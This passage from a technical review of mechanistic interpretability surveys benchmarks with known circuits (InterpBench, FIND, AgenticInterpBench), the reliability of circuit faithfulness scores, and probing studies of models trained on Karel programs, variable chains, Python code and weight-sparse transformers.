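InterpBench has since grown to 86 networks. Of the 69 additions, 59 are based on Thurnherr and Scheurer's programs and ten on further programs of the team's own. One of the original networks follows a simplified version of GPT-2's IOI circuit, which people found by hand, so the method isn't restricted to compiled programs. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat their ranking on the larger collection.

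Other researchers have built on this collection. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) added networks because the collection had too few distinct tasks to train a general circuit finder. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labelled the role of each component.

Many of the tasks are simple. More than half of the programs from TracrBench apply one function to each element separately, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime. At least seven of the 16 tasks in the ranking are similar, such as checking whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. An MLP can compute these functions without attention. These networks can show whether a method ignores irrelevant components, but they hardly test whether it can follow information through several steps.

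Each network also performs only one small task, whereas a language model combines many. Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because their networks have too few features to show superposition. They suggest training networks that each contain many circuits. The known circuits are also specified only down to whole heads and MLPs. SIIT doesn't specify how the computation within a head is split between determining where it attends and determining what it copies, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether a method identifies this split correctly.

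The strictness loss applies only to inputs from the task. A component outside the circuit could stay constant on all of them and still become active on an unusual input. This matters for methods meant to find rare or hidden behaviour, since the benchmark's labels may be wrong on the inputs that trigger it.

Every circuit in the collection except the IOI network started as a RASP program. Lindner and colleagues point out that language models predict probabilities, and that some of their components only make certain words more or less likely. RASP programs produce definite outputs and can't represent this directly. In RASP, a position also either attends to another or doesn't, while a trained head can weight positions unequally.

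Even when RASP can express a solution, a transformer may not learn it in training. Weiss and colleagues compared the attention in trained transformers with the attention their RASP programs prescribe. According to *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024), the similarity varied by task and was only partial for reversing a list. *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) adds that RASP allows complicated functions that a transformer could represent in theory but would struggle to learn. It also describes Transformer Programs, an alternative in which researchers train a restricted transformer by gradient descent and then use software to convert it into readable code. The code exactly describes the algorithm the transformer learned.

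## Known circuits as a check on evaluation scores and automated explainers

Researchers usually justify a proposed circuit in a language model with a faithfulness score, but they rarely know whether a higher score means a more accurate circuit. They can test this in a network whose circuit is already known. They can also check whether a person or an AI system correctly describes what each part of the circuit does.

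### One circuit, many scores

The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 shows how much a score depends on how researchers measure it. Its discoverers reported that the circuit alone preserved 87% of the gap between the model's output scores for the right and the wrong name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the measurement with small changes to the method.

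The original test replaced the outputs of whole components outside the circuit with averages. Replacing the signals on individual edges instead raised the median score to well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Using activations from another sentence instead of averages lowered the score. Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher results than dividing one average by the other. Scores also varied so much between sentences that the circuit matched the model poorly on many of them despite a good average.

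Miller and colleagues then examined Tracr's frac_prevs network, whose mechanism is known. The attention head in its second layer has an edge directly from the input and uses it only to get each token's position. Positions are the same in every input, so replacing the edge's signal with the signal from another input preserves this information, while replacing it with zeros destroys it. The edge therefore counts as part of the circuit when it is ablated with zeros, but not when it is ablated with the signal from another input.

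This explains an apparent failure of circuit discovery. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with activations from corrupted inputs, it did badly on both of their compiled networks, but they had graded it against the edges that matter when activations are set to zero. Miller and colleagues graded it against the edges that matter under the ablation it used, and ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly, as did two other methods they had adapted to work on edges. Even in a compiled network, researchers have to decide whether information that never changes is part of the circuit.

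### Tests that a correct circuit should pass

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. The test allowed any share between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
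- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that people had found in trained networks. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a repeated sequence, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs".

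| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| List reversal | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small trained transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | small trained transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | GPT-2 | fail | fail | fail |

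The circuits from trained networks were still far better than chance. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But the team could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half of those from the later-year circuit, without making them less faithful.

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests, so the failures aren't simply due to impossible tests. But compiled networks have no backup components. In a trained network that has them, a correct description of the mechanism it normally uses could fail the independence test. Passing the equivalence and independence tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

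They also found that when they replaced activations with those from other prompts, removing the IOI or later-year circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This did not happen when they used zeros instead, so they advise against judging a circuit only by the damage its removal causes.

### Ranking circuits of the same size

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better one. They studied ten InterpBench networks and four tasks for which people had found circuits in ordinary trained networks. The four tasks were IOI, later years, Python documentation and predicting the letters of an acronym.

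Geng and colleagues made their own alternative circuits to test the score separately from the methods that search for circuits. They replaced parts of each reference circuit, from a single part up to 75% of the circuit, with the same number of parts from outside it. This kept the size constant, so no circuit could score higher just by being larger.

They then computed two numbers for each circuit S. The first was its faithfulness on 100 prompts,

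F(S) = −average KL(full model ‖ S),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions. The second was its held-out behaviour on 100 other prompts,

Q(S) = share of answers on which S agrees with the full model.

For the later-year task, Q counted any valid later year as correct. A pair of circuits B and W is misranked if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

In other words, B reproduces the model's answers better, but W has the higher faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues computed F in three ways, replacing the signals outside the circuit with activations from other prompts (resampling), averages or zeros. They always computed Q with resampling. The table shows how often two altered circuits were misranked:

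| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |
| InterpBench (range over ten networks) | 0.7–16.3% | 1.1–21.6% | 8.4–70.2% |

Known circuits could also score lower than altered ones. In one InterpBench network, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons between the known circuit and an altered one. In these comparisons, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score agreed with the full model 61 percentage points less often, on average. Two other common measures of faithfulness did not solve the problem, misranking 6.1% and 5.2% of pairs under resampling across all 14 tasks, compared with 3.7% for KL divergence.

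The team next ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits that each method produced. These are the results under resampling for the four tasks with human-identified circuits:

| Discovery method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
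| Subnetwork probing on edges | 13.2% | 1.96 points |

Across all four methods, the rate was 18.0% with resampling, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. The corresponding rates in the InterpBench networks were lower, at 8.7%, 12.0% and 28.9%.

### How far to trust the standard

The main difficulty is that Q is also measured by intervention. A circuit can't run until something replaces the signals from outside it, and Q replaces them with activations from other prompts (resampling). If F uses zeros instead, a misranking therefore means that zeroing and resampling rank the circuits differently, which Miller and colleagues had already shown is common. One needs a reason to trust resampling more before calling the ranking from zeroing wrong.

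Geng and colleagues do offer one. Under Q, the known InterpBench circuits agree with the full network on 97–100% of answers, and agreement generally falls as more of the circuit is replaced. This is reasonable support, but the known circuit does not reliably get the highest Q either. In nine of the ten InterpBench networks, circuits found by EAP with integrated gradients had a higher average Q than the known circuit, and in the tenth both scored 100%. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with its model on only 34% of prompts. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, not whether it is the mechanism behind it.

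The high rates with zeros in InterpBench probably also reflect the constant contributions that its training permits outside the circuit, since zeros remove them.

None of this applies when F also uses resampling, yet some pairs were still misranked. F compares entire probability distributions while Q scores only the final answer, and the two use different prompts. Either difference can reverse the ranking of a close pair. In half of the misrankings among altered circuits under resampling, the loss was no more than 1 point on the human-identified tasks and about 0.5 points in InterpBench. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, 1 point is about three answers in 300, so many of these reversals could be sampling error.

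The same applies to the discovery methods, which often found circuits of nearly equal quality. On the later-year task, for example, circuits from EAP with integrated gradients had an average Q of 99.7%. Such circuits are easy to misrank, but doing so makes little difference. Some errors were more serious. Among the altered circuits under resampling, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the human-identified tasks led to a loss of at least 5 points, as did 1,138 of the 4,787 in InterpBench.

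### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so those components may compute something different than in the full model. One circuit may then score higher than another only because the replacements disrupt it less.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery experiments. In each pair, the gap in Q was at least 0.5 points and the misranking occurred on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits:

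1. They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them.
2. They randomly chose between 80% and 5% of the groups and restored the original signals there, leaving every other replacement in place.
3. They checked whether the circuit with the higher Q now had the higher faithfulness score.
4. They tried up to 50 selections per pair. A selection counted only if it worked on the first set of prompts and again on the second.

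At least one selection corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, which typically meant 17 connections into one component.

This is good evidence that the rankings depend on the replaced signals, and the second set of prompts makes it unlikely that the corrections were specific to the first set. But the search was allowed a generous 50 attempts per pair, and the pairs were close, with an average gap of 3.36 points, so the same search might also reverse many correct rankings. Counting those reversals would show whether restoring signals tends to correct rankings or just makes them unstable. Geng and colleagues do not propose restoration as a new score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not compute.

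InterpBench would allow a test that does not depend on Q. The researchers know how many parts of the known circuit each altered version keeps, so they could check whether faithfulness falls as that number falls. This standard would still be imperfect because InterpBench specifies components, so Geng and colleagues had to include every edge that leaves a listed component in order to compare edges. In the largest case, this turned 30 edges into 587, many of which may do nothing important.

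### When people supply the answer

Researchers have less to go on when the reference circuit comes from human analysis. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a software library called CircuitKIT and used it to run six discovery algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2. They measured faithfulness in two ways, with activations from corrupted prompts and with zeros. A score of 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's performance. They also counted how many of 15 attention heads from the published circuit appeared among each algorithm's 15 highest-ranked components:

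| Algorithm | Faithfulness with corrupted activations | Faithfulness with zeros | Published heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.000 | 0.883 | 60% |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.698 | 60% |
| EAP-GP | 1.000 | 0.217 | 67% |
| ACDC | 0.208 | 0.039 | 13% |
| IBCircuit | 0.490 | 0.709 | 33% |
| CD-T | 0.894 | 1.000 | 0% |

CD-T, which traces each component's contribution to the prediction without using gradients, got a perfect score with zeros but found none of the attention heads in the published circuit. If the published circuit were known to be correct and complete, this would show that a wrong circuit can get a perfect score.

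There are other explanations, however. Twelve of CD-T's 15 top components were MLPs, and the published list contains only attention heads, so at most three could have matched. The faithfulness scores also apply to a circuit with more than 15 components, and some of the published heads may have been further down the ranking. The published circuit may also be incomplete, as Gupta and colleagues' check suggested. Researchers therefore can't tell whether the score, the algorithm or the list is at fault. Seth and colleagues recommend reporting several measures together, which shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it. In a compiled network, researchers could check the source program.

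Measures of overlap can also be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a simple task, the network has proofs of p and q and must prove "p and q". In a composite task, it must prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r. The rules behind each task are known, but not how the networks solve it.

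Sheng and Fu compared circuits from two networks, an ordinary one and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. For each network, they selected the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They measured overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two sets. The overlap was 0.666, but this was weak evidence of a common mechanism. Many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, so it tended to pick the same ones in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

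In one comparison, groups of connections had an overlap of 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected from a random baseline. High overlaps need a baseline too. Extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave overlaps of 0.78–0.80, but random selections of the same size gave 0.75–0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report their baselines, tie-breaking rules and extraction methods.

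Their interventions produced clearer evidence than the overlap between networks, which is hard to interpret. In the sparse network, they removed the components that appeared in the circuit for a composite task but not in the circuits for the simple tasks it combines. Accuracy on the composite tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed at 99.5% or more. The extracted circuits can thus be used to identify components that matter specifically for combining rules.

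### Describing functions in words

After finding a circuit, researchers still have to explain what its parts do. They increasingly use language models to write these explanations, and they can grade the results when they already know what the parts do.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, tested descriptions of functions rather than circuits. It included more than 2,000 functions with known definitions. Some operated on numbers or strings, and others imitated parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to words about road transport. Some had exceptions, such as one that returned a country's capital unless the country was in South America. The language model describing a function could run it on inputs of its choice but could not see how it was implemented.

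The best model at the time, GPT-4, wrote sufficiently accurate code for 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions in words scored higher, partly because their test was more lenient. A second model read each description and picked the matching example from three options, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 succeeded on 82% of the string functions by this measure.

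GPT-4's choice of experiments was a major limitation. It tended to start with common words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. Its success rate on functions of this kind rose from 56% to 89% when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it some examples to start from. Without such examples, it failed to describe 48% of all the functions adequately, and it often missed exceptions that affected only a small part of the input range.

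FIND tests only whether a description matches a function's behaviour, so the same description would count as correct for both Hao's counter network and the finite-state network that does the same task.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

AgenticInterpBench, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tests explanations of mechanisms. Khan, Kohli and colleagues took 84 InterpBench networks and used the source programs to label the role of all 163 components in their circuits:

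| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | transforms the value at each position separately | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | merges two or more signals | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | detects whether a token has some property | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | summarises several positions, for example by counting | attention | 32 |
| Router | copies a value from one position to another | attention | 11 |

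Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and five examples of the network's inputs and outputs. For each component, it records activations, proposes a hypothesis, and writes code for an intervention to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, for up to three attempts in total. Finally, it assigns roles to the components and describes the whole task.

In the frac_prevs network, for example, the agent found that the first MLP produced similar outputs for all tokens except x, for which the output was very different. It proposed that the MLP detects x, then swapped the MLP's output between an x and another token. The network responded almost exactly as if the token itself had changed. The agent correctly labelled the MLP an indicator.

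Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two other models graded the written answers, and the lower grade counted:

| Model | Correct roles | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

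The figures for roles are less impressive than they look, because the agent knows whether a component is an MLP or an attention head. Without running any experiments, it could label every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator and be right for 104 of the 163 components (64%). The description scores are more informative, and the best was only 0.59.

A correct task description is also weak evidence that an agent understood the mechanism, because the agent can often guess the task from the five examples. The instructions told it to trust the examples if they conflicted with its findings about the components. On a subset of 31 networks, the team compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both. Both described 77% of the tasks correctly, but Claude Code carried out an intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the network.

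To find out where HyVE went wrong, people graded its steps for 17 components. The three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, and the problems arose in testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more reliable code but often tested only part of its hypothesis. In one network that flags spam words, an agent proposed that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens, but its experiment didn't test this. Many of the coding errors were simple, such as arrays of the wrong shape or positions off by one because of the start marker, and better tools might prevent them.

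An agent can score moderately well on this benchmark with plausible but untested guesses. When the team skipped the tests and kept each agent's first hypothesis, the share of correct task descriptions fell from 83% to 69% for Gemini, from 75% to 65% for Claude, and only from 63% to 60% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4's description score fell from 0.46 to 0.45. The circuits are also small, averaging about two components each.

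Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B, using a published circuit for sums of three numbers. Its ten components include attention heads that move the numbers to the last position, and later parts that seem important but have little effect when removed. No source program exists for this circuit, so the team worked out the reference roles from its own interventions. Three people then graded the agents' descriptions:

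| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark but did by far the worst here. It often relied on the logit lens, which converts a component's activations directly into predictions about the next token. Gemini described some components as causes of the answer because they appear to contain it when viewed this way, although removing them makes little difference. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal suggests that success on small semi-synthetic networks may not carry over to circuits with redundant parts.

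## Source code: labels from parsers and interpreters

Models trained on source code are much closer to ordinary language models than the small networks in InterpBench are, and researchers can still get many of the correct labels from a parser and an interpreter. English has no equivalent of either tool, so people have to label its grammar by judgement and can't run a paragraph to find out what is true after each sentence.

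Parsers and interpreters give exact labels, but not for the meaning of names and comments, which are written in natural language. In `total_price = 0  # empty the basket`, the parser can identify an assignment and a comment but not what either is about. A model might guess from the name alone that the value is a number. We also don't fully know the distribution that real code comes from, because no grammar specifies which programs people write and how often. Neither parsers nor interpreters show how a trained network processes a program.

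### A robot on a grid

Artificial programs avoid the first two problems. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) asked whether a model trained only on text can learn what programs do. They used Karel, a teaching language whose commands steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version had five commands (`move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`) and no loops or conditions, so every command produces exactly one new state.

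The training set contained 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands, each run on five random grids. Each training example listed the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program. The text never showed a grid partway through a program. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict this text one token at a time. It was tested on writing programs for 10,000 new sets of grids, and by the end of training, 92.4% of its programs produced the correct result on all five grids.

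Most of this ability appeared late. For the first half of training, the model's programs were often repetitive, and only about 10% were correct. At one point it wrote nine `pickMarker` commands no matter what the grids contained. Its programs became much more varied over the next quarter, but accuracy reached only 25%. The rest of the improvement came in the final quarter.

As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard saved its activations and averaged them over the layers. They also ran the program's commands to get the robot's true state. They trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a one-layer MLP and 82.3% for a two-layer MLP. During the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

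The larger probes may have done better because they executed some of the commands themselves. A powerful probe could learn to do this even if the activations held only the starting grids and a list of commands. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks can't rule this out because they use random labels, which a probe can't produce by executing commands.

### Giving the commands new meanings

Jin and Rinard instead kept the commands and changed what they do. They tried two sets of new meanings, "flip" and "adversarial":

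| Command | Meaning under flip | Meaning under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | turn left |

The control has four steps:

1. Take a program that the model has written, along with the saved activations.
2. Execute the same commands from the same starting grid, using the new meanings, and record the new states.
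3. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe of the same size trained on the original states.

Suppose the robot starts out facing north, with no obstacles nearby, and the program is `move turnRight move turnLeft`. The three sets of meanings produce these states:

| Command | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
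| `move` | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | at the start, facing west |
| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing south |
| `turnLeft` | 1 north and 1 east, facing north | 1 north and 1 west, facing north | 1 west, facing west |

If the activations hold only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of these columns about equally well. If they hold the robot's real state, the new probes are at a disadvantage, because they have to work out a fictional state from the real one. The new probes did do worse:

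| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model represents what its programs do, and that the probes did not supply all of this themselves.

Flip is a fairer test than the adversarial meanings, although it produces smaller gaps. Under flip, the robot follows a mirror image of its original path, which is no harder to compute. Under the adversarial meanings, four of the five commands turn the robot, up from two, so even a probe that executed a plain list of commands would have more turns to track. With flip, the gap is 5.9 points for the linear probe and only 1.7 for the two-layer MLP.

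Even flip isn't a perfectly matched control. The model's input includes the resulting grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings, so a record of the text would contain more clues about the original states than about the flipped ones. The control makes it unlikely that the activations hold only the starting grids and the commands, but a record that also includes the resulting grids could still explain some of the gap.

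The same problem affects a second finding. Jin and Rinard trained probes to predict the robot's state after commands that the model had not yet written, and compared them with a baseline that knows the current state and assumes it will not change. Two commands ahead, the two-layer MLP scored 77.3% and the baseline 75.6%, which they take as a sign that the model plans ahead. But the difference is small, the smaller probes did not beat the baseline, and the resulting grids already show where the program has to finish.

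Jin and Rinard's control, which they call an intervention, changes the labels but not the network, so it can't show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose the next command. Li and colleagues tested whether an Othello model uses the board state in this way, by editing the model's representation of the board.

### Following a chain of variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, did intervene on the activations. Their programs had 16 assignments and a final query. This is a shorter one:

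```
b = 7
d = b
a = 4
c = a
e = c
#e:
```

The answer is 4, because e takes its value from c, c from a, and a is 4. The first two lines are distractors that don't affect the answer. In the real programs, the answer was between one and four assignments away, and irrelevant chains could also branch off the relevant one. A transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters learned the task from 450,000 programs and answered more than 99.9% of new ones correctly.

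The network learned in three stages. In the first 800 steps, it learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56%, mostly by giving the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. In the example, the first-line rule would give 7. The rule worked so often because the sampling procedure favoured long chains, which tend to begin early in the program. Much later in training, accuracy rose to 99% as the network learned to follow the chains. Five more training runs from different random starts went through the same stages.

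To trace the mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the root of the chain, for example from 4 to 9, and ran the model on the altered program. They then copied activations from this run into the original run, one position and layer at a time, to see where this changed the answer to 9. When the answer was not on the first two lines, the number moved along the chain from `4` to the `a` in `c = a`, then to the `c` in `e = c`, and then to the query. A few attention heads did most of the moving, and one of them handled both the second and third steps.

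Even after the network learned to follow chains, it still used an earlier shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the earliest layers usually moved the number straight to the end of the program. This explains why accuracy fell sharply for these programs if they had fewer than 14 lines or more than 17, while the network handled programs of 2 to 25 lines well if the answer was on the second line or later.

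Wu and colleagues also found 10 directions that encode the number and 26 that encode the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions had the predicted effect in 92.17% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87.08%.

A linear probe for the program's full state, by contrast, failed. After each line, it had to give the values of all 26 possible variables. In the best layer, it got 30.87% of the variables that had a value right, and the whole state right only 8.90% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network tracks only the assignments it needs. But the query comes last and the network reads from left to right, so its activations on earlier lines can't depend on which variable the query will name. More probably, each line's activations hold that line's own variable and value, so the state is spread across the program. The interpreter's labels were correct,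 but they don't show where the network stores the state, and the probe tried to read all of it from one place.

The account of the mechanism is also incomplete. The network remained accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments, although it had trained on chains of at most four. If the number advanced by one assignment per layer, starting around layer 6, it would reach the last layer long before the end of a 13-assignment chain.

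### Syntax and values in real code

Early work on models of real code concentrated on syntax. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tried to recover the complete syntax tree of a piece of code from a model's activations. They used the parser tree-sitter to produce the correct trees for code in Python, JavaScript and Go, including 20,000 training examples in each language.

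Trees vary in size, so the probe predicts a height and a label for each gap between neighbouring tokens. The height is that of the lowest node that contains both tokens. For `y * x + 1`, where the multiplication comes first, the correct values are:

| Gap | Height | Label |
|---|---|---|
| between `y` and `*` | 2 | product |
| between `*` and `x` | 1 | filler |
| between `x` and `+` | 3 | sum |
| between `+` and `1` | 1 | filler |

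The filler nodes are there because the method requires every node to split in two. To rebuild the tree, one cuts the code at the greatest height, which separates `y * x` from `+ 1`, and then repeats this within each part. The probe projects the activations onto a small subspace and uses the squared distance between neighbouring tokens as the height. A node in the rebuilt tree counts as correct if its label, first token and last token all match the parser's. These are the F1 scores in each model's best layer:

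| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.371 | 0.364 | 0.469 |
| RoBERTa | 0.684 | 0.658 | 0.765 |
| CodeBERTa | 0.668 | 0.646 | 0.785 |
| CodeT5 | 0.702 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.755 | 0.720 | 0.822 |

The low scores for random layers show that the probe can't parse code from arbitrary activations. But RoBERTa was trained on English books and Wikipedia, and in two of the three languages it beat one of the last three models in the table, which were trained on code. Hernández López and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa captures some of the syntax of code. Another possibility is that any model trained on text represents how each token relates to its neighbours, and that the probe learned from its 20,000 examples how to turn brackets, keywords and punctuation into a tree. Only the difference between RoBERTa and the code models, about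 0.07 at most in Python, is evidence of what training on code adds. CodeBERTa has half as many layers as RoBERTa, so comparing those two is less fair.

Later studies use simpler labels on newer models. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), for example, probes each layer for the type of syntax node that each token belongs to. These labels need baselines even more, since the token `def` alone is almost enough to identify a function definition.

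The values an interpreter computes are a harder test, because many of them don't appear in the code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used an interpreter to record the final value of a variable in real Python functions, then tested whether a probe could read that value from the activations of four code models. On three of the models, the probe was 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing from the full list of possible values. But guessing only among values already in the prompt would be right about 31% of the time, and the probe wasn't reliably better than that on any of the four models. The paper concludes that the probe can't separate what the model has computed from what the prompt already shows.

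Retraining probes on shuffled labels, a common check, would have missed this, because a probe that merely picks out a number from the prompt would also do badly on shuffled labels and so pass. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) uses this check when probing coding agents for properties of the programs they work on. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a probe may be able to read an answer that the model's remaining layers cannot, so even when a probe genuinely finds the answer, the model might not use it.

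### Circuits in models trained on Python

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made the network itself easier to interpret. They trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

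They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when everything else was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ("dense") models that predicted code equally well.

The team then worked out three of the circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double quotation marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quotation mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

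Another circuit determines whether to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another, with `]]`. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens, and a second head detects whether the average is above a threshold. Bhattamishra and colleagues had found similar averaging in networks trained on brackets. Averaging is a weakness here because a nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens has the same average as a flat list with one in 20.

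Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two mistakes. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make the model treat a flat list as nested, and a very long nested list should make it write `]` instead of `]]`. Both predictions were right. The second held for the complete model as well as the circuit, and for dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence than a faithfulness score because they come from inputs that were not used to find the circuit.

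The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` should follow it. One head copies the variable's name to the position of its value, `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, another head uses the name to find that position and retrieve the type. Wu and colleagues found much the same arrangement in their artificial programs, where the activations at a value's position also encoded the variable's name.

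Nobody knew these mechanisms in advance, so the circuits are not ground truth in the way a compiled program is. Gao and colleagues also chose the three tasks because their circuits looked simple. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of the same ability, so the method can't produce a competitive language model.

The replication *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* showed that the search for small circuits can also go wrong. It used sparse models trained on simple English stories. One test used a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and the search found a circuit with about 30 nodes and over 95% accuracy. In another test, the search used only sentences that mention a man and a woman, and it often returned a circuit that failed whenever both people were the same sex. The full model got 81%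 of the same-sex sentences right, so it must have been using something else.

The replication removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. The replication's results are a reason to distrust circuits supported only by their size and accuracy. The bracket circuit has more support because it correctly predicted the full model's mistakes.

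A different approach avoids the search altogether. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested one weight at a time on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places in a short Python function. To test the description, they restored the weight only where the function applies:

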